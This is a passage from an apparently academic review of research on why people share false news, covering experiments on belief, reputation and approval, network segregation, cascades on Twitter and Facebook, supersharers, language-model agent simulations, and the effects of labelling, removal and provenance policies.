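Some people share stories they know to be false. Effron, Qiu and Shulman (2026), in *Moral Deliberation Reduces People's Intentions to Share Headlines*, ran five experiments with 2,509 social media users in the United States and Britain. Listing reasons why it would be ethical or unethical to share a headline made people less willing to share fake news, even when it was labelled false. This effect was larger when the fake news suited their politics. Since those headlines were already labelled false, the exercise probably worked by changing how wrong it seemed to share them. None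 of the three main models includes a moral concern that people notice only when they stop to think.

Sharing out of habit would depart even further from the models. Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023) argue that much misinformation spreads because frequent users share without much thought. In two of their studies, people who shared more false headlines also shared more true ones, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.68. Habit could explain these correlations, but so could the models if some people lose less utility by sharing or enjoy approval more. Transparent Replications tried to reproduce the results of one of these studies from the original data and code, and found many problems (*Report #12*).

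### What happens to sharing when belief changes?

The clearest way to test whether belief affects sharing is to change belief without changing the story. Vellani, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation*, did this by repeating statements. They showed 160 people 30 short health statements, half true and half false. The participants then saw these statements again, mixed with 30 new ones, and rated each from 1 to 100 for truth and for how much they wanted to share it with other participants.

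| | Rated truth, new | Rated truth, repeated | Wish to share, new | Wish to share, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True statements | 73.8 | 77.0 | 51.9 | 53.9 |
| False statements | 39.6 | 44.0 | 25.8 | 27.8 |

Repeating a statement made people more inclined to believe it and slightly more inclined to share it. Overall, the wish to share rose by about 0.6 points for each extra point of rated truth. A second experiment with 100 people and general-knowledge statements gave similar results. Each person saw a random selection of the statements twice, so repetition must have caused both increases. Whether belief caused the increase in sharing is less certain, since a familiar statement may also be more appealing for other reasons. Vellani and colleagues found that repetition was no longer linked to sharing once they accounted for belief, but this analysis relies on a correlation.

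These participants also shared far more selectively than those who saw political headlines. True statements scored 34 points higher than false ones for truth and 26 points higher for sharing. Nearly half of the participants rated truth first, which may have kept accuracy in mind, and the statements gave them little chance to help their party. But the lack of politics cannot fully explain the result, because headlines about COVID-19 also produced a gap between judged truth and sharing.

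Repetition tends to make people believe a statement more, which conflicts with Bloch and colleagues' assumption that people learn nothing from hearing a rumour a second time. A person who applied Bayes' rule would also not become more confident when the same researcher showed her the same statement twice. But *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* describes the effect as robust for people aged 5 to 80 and for many kinds of content, including rumours. A rumour could therefore become more believable to someone just because she hears it from two friends who got it from the same source.

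Fact-checks also change belief, but in Guriev and colleagues' experiment they changed sharing by much more than the change in belief can explain. Offering a fact-check lowered the average estimated probability that a false tweet was true by 6 percentage points, from 39 to 33 per cent, and lowered the proportion of people who shared a false tweet by 14 points. When Guriev and colleagues simulated the effect of the changed beliefs alone, sharing hardly changed. They attribute nearly all of the drop to concern for reputation and the effort of dealing with the fact-checks.

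Belief may still have a substantial effect on sharing. Participants opened only about half of the fact-checks. If the unopened ones had no effect on belief, each one that someone read lowered belief by about 13 points on average. Even that is a modest change, so the experiment does not show what would happen to sharing if people stopped believing a story altogether.

### How much weight does each motive carry?

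Guriev and colleagues also estimated the motives behind sharing. In their model, people want to look well informed, persuade their followers, and show them which side they are on. They compared people who gave different answers about the same tweet, which removes the effect of some tweets being more interesting than others. People were more likely to pick a tweet to share if they thought it was true, and also if it suited their politics. Thinking it was true had a larger effect when the tweet suited their politics.

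The last result helps to separate two motives for sharing, persuading others and showing loyalty. People who want to persuade should choose stories their followers are likely to believe, whereas people who want to show loyalty should choose ones their followers are likely to doubt, because only a committed partisan would share something so dubious. Since people preferred congenial stories that were also believable, Guriev and colleagues conclude that persuasion outweighs showing loyalty. This supports Hsu and colleagues' assumption that people share to persuade.

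However, a wish for approval could produce the same pattern. Like-minded followers may give more likes and reshares to a congenial story if they also believe it, and Guriev and colleagues' model has no separate term for this. In the model, reputation is also the only reason to prefer true stories. A person who disliked misleading her friends, even if nobody could find out, would look the same in the data as someone protecting her reputation. The estimates show that belief and party both matter, but the explanation of why comes from the model.

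Experiments on audiences give more direct evidence for the approval motive. *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media* (Marie and Petersen, 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,735 and 1,637 people, in which participants were more willing to share congenial news when the audience was like-minded, whether the news was true or false. The paper also links a survey of 1,308 American Twitter users to what they had shared. Users who thought their followers were one standard deviation more like-minded shared from congenial real-news sites 47 per cent more often and from uncongenial ones 26 per cent less often.

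The Twitter data are much less clear about false news. With one list of false-news sites, users with more like-minded followers shared about half as much congenial false news, though this narrowly missed statistical significance. With another list, they shared 70 per cent more. The evidence that like-minded audiences encourage people to share false stories therefore comes mainly from the two experiments.

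These findings fit the approval model better than Hsu and colleagues' voting model. In the approval model, Ruth shares only among other Ruths. In the voting model, she gains only by changing votes, so she should prefer an audience of Toms. But Marie and Petersen also found that people share to mobilise their own side, a motive that neither model includes. Someone who wants her supporters to vote, donate or protest may share with them even if she does not care about their approval.

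Fear for one's reputation works in the opposite direction. *Why do so few people share fake news?* (Altay, Hacquin and Mercier, 2020) reports four experiments with 3,656 people, in which sharing fake news did hard-to-repair damage to the reputation of a person or news outlet, even when the news suited people's politics. This supports the approval model's assumption that criticism harms the sharer, but suggests that critics need not come from the other side. If the Ruths found out that an article was false, they too might think less of the Ruth who had shared it. A filter bubble would then weaken this deterrent less than the model predicts, although the Ruths would also be less likely to notice the error.

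People also change what they share when the rewards change. *From likes to trusts* (Ceylan and Wood, 2026) describes experiments with a button that lets users mark a post as trustworthy. Users marked accurate posts this way more often than inaccurate ones. Those who received the marks then shared more posts that were accurate and fewer that were interesting but inaccurate. In the approval model, the gain from a reshare does not depend on accuracy in this way, although the platform could change that.

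### Does dislike of the other party drive sharing?

An experiment that reduced partisans' dislike of the other side did not change their sharing, although this dislike may be why partisans share hostile stories. Osmundsen and colleagues had found in 2021 that people who felt more negatively about the opposing party shared more false news. Calianos, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Affective Polarization Does Not Affect False News Sharing or Truth Discernment*, tested whether the dislike caused the sharing. Their 785 participants played a game with what they thought was a supporter of the other party, who gave them either $8 or nothing in each of two rounds. The participants then rated, from 1 to 6, how likely they would be to share six true and six false headlines.

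People who had received the money felt warmer towards the other party, but their intention to share false headlines was 0.12 points higher than in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.28, so the game is unlikely to have reduced the sharing of false headlines by much. But it improved feelings by only about 0.15 standard deviations, and a much larger change in feelings might still affect sharing. Anderson, Byles and colleagues (2026) again report no measurable effect in the journal version of the same study.

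Party loyalty may also matter less for sharing than for belief in some settings. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), participants rated how accurate articles were and how worth sharing they were. Partisans showed little preference for sharing articles from their own side and often preferred articles from the political centre, while moderates responded most to political slant. Pennycook and colleagues, by contrast, found that party had a larger effect on sharing than on belief. The two studies used different headlines and questions, so the effect of party may depend on whether a story could benefit people's own side.

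### Do people do what they say?

Survey answers about sharing are better at predicting which stories people share than how often they share them. Calianos and colleagues cite evidence that Twitter users share more of the content that people in surveys say they would share, and that people who say they would share false news are more likely to do so. Pennycook and colleagues also note that on Twitter, as in their survey, whether a story suits a person's party predicts sharing much better than whether it is true.

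But many people who say they will share a story do not follow through. In the group that saw no warning or fact-check in Guriev and colleagues' experiment, 58 per cent chose a tweet to share, 14 per cent clicked on a button that looked like Twitter's, and only 11 per cent completed the retweet. Guriev and colleagues had added extra steps to avoid making a false tweet go viral. *Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts*, by Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev, reports an earlier experiment on Facebook, run during the 2019 European elections in France, in which each extra click greatly reduced sharing.

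This loss affects predictions about cascades. About 17 per cent of that group chose a false tweet about tax inspectors. By the usual rule, a story that 17 per cent of recipients forward can start a cascade if the people it reaches have more than 6 followers on average. If those who chose this tweet dropped out at the same rate as everyone else, only about 3 per cent of the group would have completed the retweet, and the threshold would rise to about 31 followers. A survey can therefore correctly identify the more popular of two stories but give a badly wrong estimate of whether either would spread.

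Actual sharing of false news is also much rarer than surveys might suggest. The Twitter users in Marie and Petersen's study shared 43 times as many links to real-news sites as to false-news sites, and 77 per cent shared no links to any of the political sites on the study's lists. Surveys usually show people equal numbers of true and false stories, whereas a typical feed probably contains far fewer false ones, so the difference does not mean that users are 43 times as willing to share a true story.

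Attention to accuracy seems to affect what people actually share. Pennycook and colleagues sent private messages to 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to two untrustworthy right-leaning sites, and asked them to judge the accuracy of one non-political headline. The quality of the news sources the users shared improved afterwards.

### Is it biased to trust stories that fit one's prior?

People find congenial headlines more believable, but this alone does not show that they are biased. Ruth and Tom both apply Bayes' rule, yet their estimates of the probability that the "unsafe" article is truthful differ by 23 points. The corresponding gap in Pennycook and colleagues' experiment was only 10 points.

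Some studies find that politics influences belief more strongly. Schwalbe, Joseff and colleagues (2024), in *When politics trumps truth*, studied samples of 630 and 1,100 supporters and opponents of a US presidential candidate in 2020. They found that a headline's fit with people's politics mattered more than its truth, which they call a concordance-over-truth bias. *Why resistance to facts we would rather not believe can be stronger* (2026), an episode of the podcast You Are Not So Smart about this research, emphasises that people may reject unwelcome facts more strongly than they accept welcome lies.

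Bayes' rule can produce this imbalance too. Suppose a reader with no leaning would give a true headline a 60 per cent chance of being truthful and a false one 15 per cent, because the false one looks odd. Under the assumptions of the vaccine example, someone with Tom's prior gives the true headline only 43 per cent if it contradicts him, a drop of 17 points. Someone with Ruth's prior gives the false headline 21 per cent if it agrees with her, a rise of only 6 points, because the headline was too implausible for agreement to help it much.

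Other findings are harder to explain by sound inference alone. When researchers pay people for correct answers, partisan bias in their judgements shrinks by about 30 per cent, mainly because they become more willing to believe true news from the other side. Payment does not change anyone's prior, so some of the original bias must have come from carelessness or party loyalty. Schwalbe and colleagues found that people who scored higher on a test of analytic reasoning were better at telling real headlines from fake ones when the correct answer suited their ideology. They may have used their skill selectively to defend their side, or they may have been better at combining a sound prior with clues in the headline.

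A clearer test would use a source that Ruth and Tom both believe is always truthful. By Bayes' rule, they should then trust its article equally, whatever it says about the vaccine. If Tom still trusted the article less because he disliked its message, that would be bias rather than inference from his prior.

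## Do false stories spread through real networks as the models predict?

An experiment supports the prediction that segregated networks help implausible stories to spread. The evidence on the models' other main predictions about spread is much weaker. The three predictions are:

- Segregation favours implausible stories. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, homophily increases the sharing of unreliable articles and can reduce the sharing of reliable ones.
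- News of low credibility can win in dense networks. In Hsu and colleagues' voting model, it can overtake fully credible news once people have enough followers.
- Polarisation helps unreliable articles to spread among like-minded people, and it helps low-credibility news to overtake credible news.

A full test would need to record who follows whom, who received each story, who shared it, and what each person believed beforehand. Platforms record sharing but not prior beliefs, so most studies either use people's politics as a stand-in or leave beliefs out.

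### An experiment on segregated networks

Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2023), in *Network segregation and the propagation of misinformation*, recruited 1,536 American crowd workers who called themselves liberal or conservative. They divided the workers into 16 networks, each a ring of 48 liberals and 48 conservatives, and linked each person to six neighbours. In eight segregated networks, liberals filled one half of the ring and conservatives the other, so on average 5.3 of a person's six neighbours shared their politics. In eight integrated networks, the researchers placed people at random, and the average was 3.0.

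The 32 messages were tweet-length summaries of little-known findings from social science. Half suited liberals and half suited conservatives. Half of each set were true, and Stein and colleagues made the rest false by reversing or negating the finding. One false message claimed that cannabis does no damage to adolescents' cognitive functions. A pretest with 985 other people ensured that the false messages were less plausible on average than the true ones.

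Each message started with one randomly chosen person whose politics it suited, and the software passed it to that person's six neighbours. Everyone who received it then chose once whether to share it with all their own neighbours or discard it. Participants were told to share only what they believed to be true, and they could not see their neighbours' politics or how many people had shared a message. Each of the 32 messages was run in each of the 16 networks, making 512 runs.

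| | Integrated networks | Segregated networks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a person shares a false message that suits her side, once she receives it | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| Proportion of such messages that reach her | 35.5% | 70.6% |

People in segregated networks were no more willing to share false messages, but they received twice as many false messages that suited their side. As a result, the proportion of shared messages that were false was 7.2 percentage points higher.

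A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each sharer passes a message to three people who have not seen it, and 45 per cent of sympathisers but only 15 per cent of opponents share it. In an evenly mixed network, each sharer produces an average of 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 new sharers, and the message dies out. Among sympathisers alone, each sharer produces 1.35, and the message can spread widely. If 75 per cent of sympathisers and 45 per cent of opponents share a more plausible message, it can spread in both networks, so segregation adds little to its spread. In the experiment, segregation likewise gave the biggest boost to the messages that people were least willing to share, and made no detectable difference to the most shareable ones.

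The experiment does not test the role of approval. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, sympathisers also become more willing to share a story when no critics are watching. Participants in the experiment did not know who was watching, and nobody could reward or rebuke them. A model with one fixed sharing rate for sympathisers and another for opponents would explain the results equally well.

The result also depends on false messages being harder to spread than true ones, which the researchers ensured when they chose the messages. Stein and colleagues point out that segregation helps messages that are hard to spread, whether true or false. In their simulations, segregation makes no difference in networks where almost everything spreads or almost nothing does.

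Data from Facebook fit the prediction but do not establish the cause. In *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023) analysed aggregated data on 208 million American users during the 2020 election. Most of the political news that fact-checkers had rated false circulated in a part of the news system whose audience was almost entirely conservative, and there was no liberal equivalent. Segregation may have helped these stories to spread, or publishers may simply have produced more of them for that audience. Lazer attributes much of the segregation to Pages and Groups rather than to links between users, which are the models' main subject (Northeastern Global News, *Democrats and Republicans consume very different news content on Facebook, researcher says*).

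### True and false stories on Twitter

False stories seem to spread more easily than true ones on Twitter. In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) collected about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017. Each cascade spread a story that at least one of six fact-checking organisations had investigated. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1 per cent of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people.

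The people who spread false stories had fewer followers than those who spread true ones, so better connections do not explain the difference. After allowing for differences between the original posters, Vosoughi and colleagues found that users were 70 per cent more likely to retweet a false story than a true one. Automated accounts sped up true and false stories about equally. Fact-checkers may choose unusual stories, so three students checked 13,240 cascades that the six organisations had not covered, and the results were nearly identical.

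If false stories are easier to spread than true ones, the mechanism in Stein and colleagues' experiment would mainly help true stories. In surveys, however, people are slightly more willing to share true stories than false ones. The difference was about 6 percentage points for the headlines in Pennycook and colleagues' study. Surveys and the Twitter data may cover different sorts of true and false stories, because researchers select the headlines used in surveys, whereas the Twitter data include only stories that somebody chose to post.

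A moderate difference in people's willingness to share can produce very different cascades. Suppose each sharer of a true story produces 0.5 new sharers on average, and each sharer of a false one produces 70 per cent more, or 0.85. The average cascade then has 2 people for the true story and 6.7 for the false one. Ten steps from the start, the false story has about 200 times as many new sharers on average, because the 70 per cent advantage compounds at every step.

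Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, therefore compared true and false cascades of the same size from Vosoughi and colleagues' data. The differences in shape almost disappeared. In Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021), they explain that if a true and a false story have each reached 100 people, you cannot tell which is which from the pattern of spread, but the false story is more infectious. Juul and Ugander still found differences in shape between cascades of videos, pictures, news and petitions of the same size.

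Models based on prior beliefs can predict the same shapes as the older models, in which a story passes at a fixed rate, so this result does not necessarily favour the older ones. Suppose that links form without regard to opinion, that a quarter of the population are like Ruth, and that each person decides only once whether to share. A story that everyone like Ruth shares and everyone else ignores will then produce the same shapes as one that every reader has a 25 per cent chance of sharing. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to know what the sharers believed.

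Vosoughi and colleagues' evidence on novelty comes closer to testing a belief-based model. They compared the stories that about 5,000 users had retweeted with a sample of tweets from those users' feeds over the previous 60 days. False stories differed more in topic from the earlier tweets than true stories did, and replies to false stories expressed more surprise. This fits Hsu and colleagues' models, where surprising news is more worth sharing. But surprise in those models means distance from what followers believe, and a story on an unfamiliar topic need not contradict anyone's beliefs. Vosoughi and colleagues also say they cannot claim that novelty causes retweets.

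The figures for depth are less certain than those for size. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) explains that Twitter and similar platforms credit every reshare to the original poster, which hides who the sharer got it from. Researchers have to infer the chain of reshares, and larger cascades leave more room for error.

### What Facebook's records add

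In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) studied about a billion posts that American adults reshared between July 2020 and February 2021. They used Facebook's own records of who clicked to reshare whose post. Most of their analysis covers the 12.1 million posts with at least 100 reshares, about 114,000 of which fact-checkers had rated false.

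False posts spread more slowly than other posts and through longer, narrower chains, even among cascades of the same size. Both findings conflict with those from Twitter. False posts were also less likely to reach a very large audience.

| Who started the post | All posts that reached 100,000 views | False posts that reached 100,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| A Page (such as a celebrity's or news outlet's) | 24.4% | 10.6% |
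| An ordinary user | 8.2% | 2.7% |

However, false posts had more reshares than other posts with similar sources, topics and sharers. Whether false stories spread further on Facebook therefore depends on which posts a researcher compares them with.

González-Bailón and colleagues mainly attribute the long chains to Facebook's rules. Pages and Groups lost visibility if they repeatedly posted false content, but ordinary users did not. Users started 89 per cent of the false posts and had far smaller audiences than Pages, so their posts had to travel from friend to friend. Facebook extended the penalty to users in 2021. The researchers suggest checking whether the long chains then disappeared, which would be a strong test of their explanation. If they are right, the shape of a cascade may depend more on moderation than on people's prior beliefs.

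Using fact-checkers' flags to identify false stories also limits the comparison. Facebook reduced the reach of posts that fact-checkers flagged as false, so the flag itself affected their spread, and many misleading posts were never flagged. According to a news release on EurekAlert!, Allen and colleagues studied 13,206 web links about vaccines and some 233 million American Facebook users, and estimated that unflagged misinformation increased vaccine hesitancy 46 times as much as flagged content. A study that counts only flagged stories may therefore miss most of the effect on beliefs.

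Stories can also spread widely without changing beliefs much. Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies* lists an experiment from the same project which found that reshares increased the amount of political news people saw but had no detectable effect on their beliefs or opinions. This suggests that real users often fail to persuade others, though they may still want to, as Hsu and colleagues assume.

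### Dense networks and polarised topics

The studies of Twitter and Facebook do not test whether low-credibility news outcompetes more credible news in dense networks, because they classify stories by truth rather than by how much readers trusted them. A direct test would give people the same story from either a more trusted or a less trusted source, in both sparse and dense networks.

Friend counts don't settle the question either, because a feed may not show each post to every friend. American adults on Facebook had 495 friends on average in 2020, well above the connectivity limits of about 61 and 97 in the earlier example of a report of 2. But if the feed showed each post to only one friend in seven, the effective number would be about 71, between the two limits.

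Some observational studies find more misinformation in denser networks, particularly among American conservatives. Karimi, Oliveira and Pacheco (2024), in *Misinformation Dissemination*, cite several of them and reproduce the pattern in a simulation where a hoax spreads like an infection. In one case, adding links within a minority that made up a fifth of the population raised the share of the majority who believed the hoax from about 2 to 10 per cent. But extra links would help almost any message spread in a model of this kind, whereas Hsu and colleagues' prediction is specifically about less credible news.

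The closest evidence on whether lower credibility reduces spread in a large, well-connected network comes from community notes, which are corrections that X users write and attach to posts. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) compares each post that received a note with an estimate of how it would have spread without one. The notes considerably reduced engagement. They may have done so by making posts less credible, but a note also warns people that they may look foolish if they share the post, so the result does not isolate the effect of credibility.

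Some evidence suggests that polarisation helps false stories spread. In Vosoughi and colleagues' data, false political stories reached 20,000 people nearly three times as fast as other false stories reached 10,000. False political stories also increased in number around the American elections of 2012 and 2016. Politics is probably more polarised than the other topics, such as natural disasters and business, but it also differs in how many people care about it and how much effort campaigns put into it. Stein and colleagues' simulations predict that segregation matters more when the two sides differ more in what they will share, but their experiment did not vary this difference. A better test would follow one topic as people's views on it moved apart.

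### A few accounts do most of the sharing

A very small group of people shares most false news. In *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (2024), Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg followed 664,391 registered American voters on Twitter from August to November 2020. Of these voters, 2,107 "supersharers" (one in 315) posted 80 per cent of the links to fake-news sites. The average supersharer posted about 1,250 times as many of these links as the average voter outside the group. Similarly, González-Bailón and colleagues estimate that about 1 per cent of Facebook users account for most reshares of misinformation.

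About 5 per cent of the voters followed at least one supersharer, and the supersharers supplied nearly a quarter of the fake news available to their average follower. The supersharers were 58 years old on average, 59 per cent were women, and 64 per cent were registered Republicans. Few appeared to be automated accounts. Three quarters of their posts were retweets, and they posted far more links to other political news than to fake-news sites.

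Such a small group can determine whether a story spreads. Suppose one person in 315 shares every false story she receives and everyone else shares one in 1,000. If links form at random, a story can cascade only if people have more than about 240 followers on average. Without the supersharers, they would need about 1,000. The supersharers make about three quarters of the shares in this example, close to their real proportion.

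A survey of 1,000 of these voters would include only about three supersharers. Surveys may therefore describe typical users' motives accurately but provide little information about the people who do most of the sharing. The example in which everyone resembles either Ruth or Tom has the same problem.

In Hsu and colleagues' voting model, a few people with extreme priors can be enough to spread a less credible report. But real supersharers may differ from other people in how much effort sharing takes them, how much they enjoy approval, or how strong their habits are, rather than in their priors. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues do not know whether supersharers are activists, share fake news unintentionally, or set out to mislead. Finding out would require measuring their beliefs as well as counting their posts.

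### Simulations with language-model agents

Some researchers now simulate sharing with agents that run on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The results depend heavily on the set-up. In *Simulating Rumor Spreading in Social Networks using LLM Agents*, Hu, Liakopoulos and colleagues (2025) varied the network, the agents' personas and how the rumour passed between them. The rumour reached between none and 83 per cent of the agents.

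Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, simulated networks of 1,000 agents running a small open-weight model, Mistral 7B. They told each agent how many accounts it followed and how many of these had shared a political post, then asked whether it would share the post too. If 2 of 10 accounts had shared it, the agent almost never did. If 20 of 100 had, the agent shared it between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post. Measuring these responses in single agents let them predict how far posts would spread in the whole network. They tested the predictions on populations of language models rather than people, and gave every agent the same instructions, with no differences in prior belief.

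Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) compared language models with people in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*. They used three surveys with 1,571 respondents in total and gave several models each respondent's profile, including attitudes and personal network. The models then answered the same questions about false claims as the respondents had. The table shows the rank correlation between believing a claim and being willing to share it, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together.

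| Survey | Human respondents | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Public health, United States | 0.606 | 0.925 |
| Climate change, United States | 0.418 | 0.956 |
| Pandemic politics, South Korea | 0.342 | 0.749 |

The simulated respondents shared what they believed much more consistently than the real ones did. The models' answers were also far too predictable, with profiles explaining between 58 and 87 per cent of the variation, compared with between 4 and 23 per cent for people's answers. Information about a respondent's personal network helped to predict people's answers but made almost no difference to the models' answers.

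Because these agents link belief and sharing too closely, a network of them could seem to confirm the theory that people share according to their beliefs even if the theory is wrong. Choi and colleagues found that changing the order or format of the profiles did not remove the problem.

*TeleTwin* (2026) describes a simulation of the messaging service Telegram that models its agents on specific real channels, and compares the results with real data that the researchers had held back. This is a stronger check than judging whether simulated conversations look plausible. But a simulation could reproduce the number of forwarded messages for the wrong reasons, so researchers would also need to compare the agents' beliefs with those of real users.

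## Which measures reduce false stories when sharing depends on belief?

Labelling or removing some false stories makes people trust the rest more, including false ones that were missed. If readers know that a platform removes misinformation, they take a story's presence there as a sign that it is true. Researchers call this the implied truth effect.

Suppose the platform removes half of the misinformation from the outlet in the vaccine example. Of every 24 articles, 8 truthful ones and 8 pieces of misinformation remain. Ruth's estimate of the chance that a remaining "unsafe" article is truthful rises from 43 to 60 per cent, and Tom's from 20 to 33 per cent. In general, if the platform removes a fraction δ of the misinformation, a reader with prior b estimates this chance as b/(b + 1 − δ). The same formula applies to unlabelled articles if the platform labels misinformation instead of removing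 it.

Labels still reduce average belief in misinformation if readers apply Bayes' rule and know how much misinformation the platform labels. If the platform labels half of it, Ruth gives each unlabelled false story a 60 per cent chance of being truthful and each labelled one no chance, so her average belief in misinformation falls from 43 to 30 per cent. Labels can do harm if readers overestimate how much the platform has checked, or if a little extra trust in unlabelled stories is enough to make them share.

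### What happens to headlines without a label

In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) ran two experiments to test whether putting warning tags on some false headlines makes people believe the untagged ones more. The first had 5,271 participants, some of whom saw a "disputed" tag on half of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, this group rated the tagged headlines 0.187 for accuracy and the untagged false ones 0.229. Participants who saw no tags rated false headlines 0.220. The tag thus lowered belief in the headlines that carried it and raised belief in the other false ones, but both effects were small, perhaps because many people overlooked the tag.

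In the second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. One group saw no stamps, another saw a red "FALSE" stamp on three quarters of the false headlines, and a third group also saw a "TRUE" stamp on three quarters of the true ones.

| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
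| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | | | 46.0% |

In the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, 38 per cent thought fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines. Adding "TRUE" stamps reduced this to 16 per cent and removed the implied truth effect, but it also made people less willing to share true headlines that nobody had checked.

The "FALSE" stamps reduced the sharing of false headlines overall. With three quarters of the false headlines stamped, people would have shared about 21 per cent of all false headlines, compared with 30 per cent without stamps. Pennycook and colleagues calculate that labels would increase the spread of false news if they covered less than about a third of it. This calculation assumes that the implied truth effect stays the same size when labels are rarer. Pennycook and colleagues point out that the effect may shrink if people believe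 that most headlines go unchecked, as Bayes' rule also predicts.

The stamps had a larger effect on headlines that suited people's politics. Sharing of false ones fell from 33.7 to 16.7 per cent, while sharing of other false headlines fell from 26.0 to 14.7 per cent. The vaccine example shows the same pattern. A label that proves the article is misinformation lowers Ruth's estimate by 43 points and Tom's by 20, because he trusted the article less to begin with.

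### When removal helps the remaining misinformation to spread

In the approval model of Acemoglu and colleagues, removing some misinformation can lead the platform to show the rest to more people. Without removal, the platform shows the "unsafe" article only to the Ruths, because the Toms would dislike it and so discourage the Ruths from sharing it. As the platform removes more misinformation, the Toms come to trust what is left. Once they trust it enough to share it, the platform gains by connecting the two groups.

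Acemoglu and colleagues put this point at δ = ¼. Tom then thinks a surviving article is 25 per cent likely to be truthful, and he is indifferent between sharing and ignoring it if everyone else shares it. They conclude that between δ = ¼ and δ = ½, misinformation reaches more people than it would with no removal.

But Tom can also dislike the article, and at δ = ¼ he gains about 0.08 by doing so. Under the example's payoffs, he prefers sharing only once δ reaches 0.35. Between 0.25 and 0.35, the platform gets the same engagement whether or not it connects the groups, because the Ruths now trust the article enough to share it in front of the Toms. If the platform connects the groups, the Toms still see the article, but they dislike it.

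| Misinformation removed | Who sees the rest | Proportion of the original misinformation that reaches the average person |
|---|---|---|
| none | the Ruths | 50% |
| 20% | the Ruths | 40% |
| 30% | the Ruths, or everyone | 35% or 70% |
| 40% | everyone | 60% |
| 50% | everyone | 50% |
| 80% | everyone | 20% |

By the paper's figures, removing between 25 and 50 per cent of the misinformation therefore does harm. The range narrows to between 35 and 50 per cent if the platform connects the groups only when it gains from this. Both ranges depend on the size of the payoffs, and the example's reward for each reshare is 50 per cent above the paper's limit. At the limit, the Toms join in only when half of the misinformation is gone, and the 35 to 50 per cent range disappears. If the Toms were less sceptical, with a prior of 0.4 instead of ¼, they would join in at 20 per cent, and removing between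 20 and 50 per cent would again do harm.

Counting how much misinformation people see also overstates the damage, because truthful articles spread further too. Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by how far people's beliefs end up from the truth. They assume that anyone who does not see the article uses another source. In the example, that source is right 80 per cent of the time, and the harm to people's beliefs ends once the platform removes about 43 per cent of the misinformation.

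The same pattern holds in general. For unreliable content, a regulator that can find only a little misinformation, or nearly all of it, should remove everything it finds. Over some range in between, it should remove less than it finds. For reliable content, it should always remove as much misinformation as it can.

### Provenance, targets and limits on segregation

A provenance rule makes the platform show where a story came from, such as the medical study behind a claim, so that users can check the story. In the model, each user who receives misinformation has the same independent chance of spotting it. If that chance is 30 per cent, three readers in a row will miss a false article about 34 per cent of the time, whereas a regulator who removes 30 per cent of misinformation never catches the other 70 per cent. Acemoglu and colleagues find that a strong enough provenance rule works better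 than equally strong removal, partly because users become more careful when others might catch them sharing misinformation.

A moderately strong rule can backfire, because people trust a story more if they think earlier readers have checked it, as in Papanastasiou's model. The paper's example of this is fragile. In the example, users spot misinformation three times in 16, and the platform shows the article to two people, one after the other, before everyone else. The first thinks the article is only 48 per cent likely to be truthful, and only one follower could approve of her sharing it. Given the example's payoffs, she would share it only if the whole network had at most 12 people.

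A performance target limits the proportion of shares that may contain misinformation. The platform decides how to meet the target, and the regulator fines it if an audit finds a violation. Suppose an audit catches violations one time in five and the fine equals 100 days of revenue. The platform expects to lose 20 days' revenue by ignoring the target, so it will comply if doing so costs 15 days' revenue but not if a stricter target raises the cost to 30. Stricter targets therefore need larger fines or audits that catch violations more often.

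A regulator can also limit segregation by capping how much more likely links are within groups than between them. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for unreliable content, any cap above a certain level improves welfare, though they warn that caps need careful calibration. Their proposition is hard to reconcile with the two-group example. If links within groups can be at most 7/3 times as likely as links between them, Ruth has too many critics to gain by sharing, so the article stops spreading. If the cap is looser, she still shares, and the article now reaches the Toms as well, which can double its audience.

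### Careful readers and naive readers

The same policy can help people who take news at face value and mislead people who reason carefully about it. Mostagir and Siderius (2022), in *When do Misinformation Policies (not) Work?*, compare a Bayesian population with a naive one. Bayesian users know that misinformation exists but not which side most of it supports. Naive users believe each article, then repeatedly average their beliefs with their neighbours'.

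Suppose the vaccine is unsafe and 100 articles are in circulation. Sixty are ordinary journalism, which is right 80 per cent of the time, so 48 of these say "unsafe" and 12 say "safe". The other 40 are misinformation, of which 3 say "unsafe" and 37 say "safe". Naive users follow the 51 to 49 majority and correctly conclude that the vaccine is unsafe. Bayesian users notice that a safe vaccine could produce the same count, with 12 ordinary articles and 39 false ones saying "unsafe". Ruth and Tom can each assume that most of the misinformation supports the other's view, so both keep their original views.

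If every split of the misinformation is equally likely, naive users go wrong 5 per cent of the time in this example, and Bayesian users fail to agree on the truth 10 per cent of the time. This fits the paper's theorem that a Bayesian population needs a stricter limit on misinformation to achieve the same error rate as a naive one.

| Policy | Bayesian users | Naive users |
|---|---|---|
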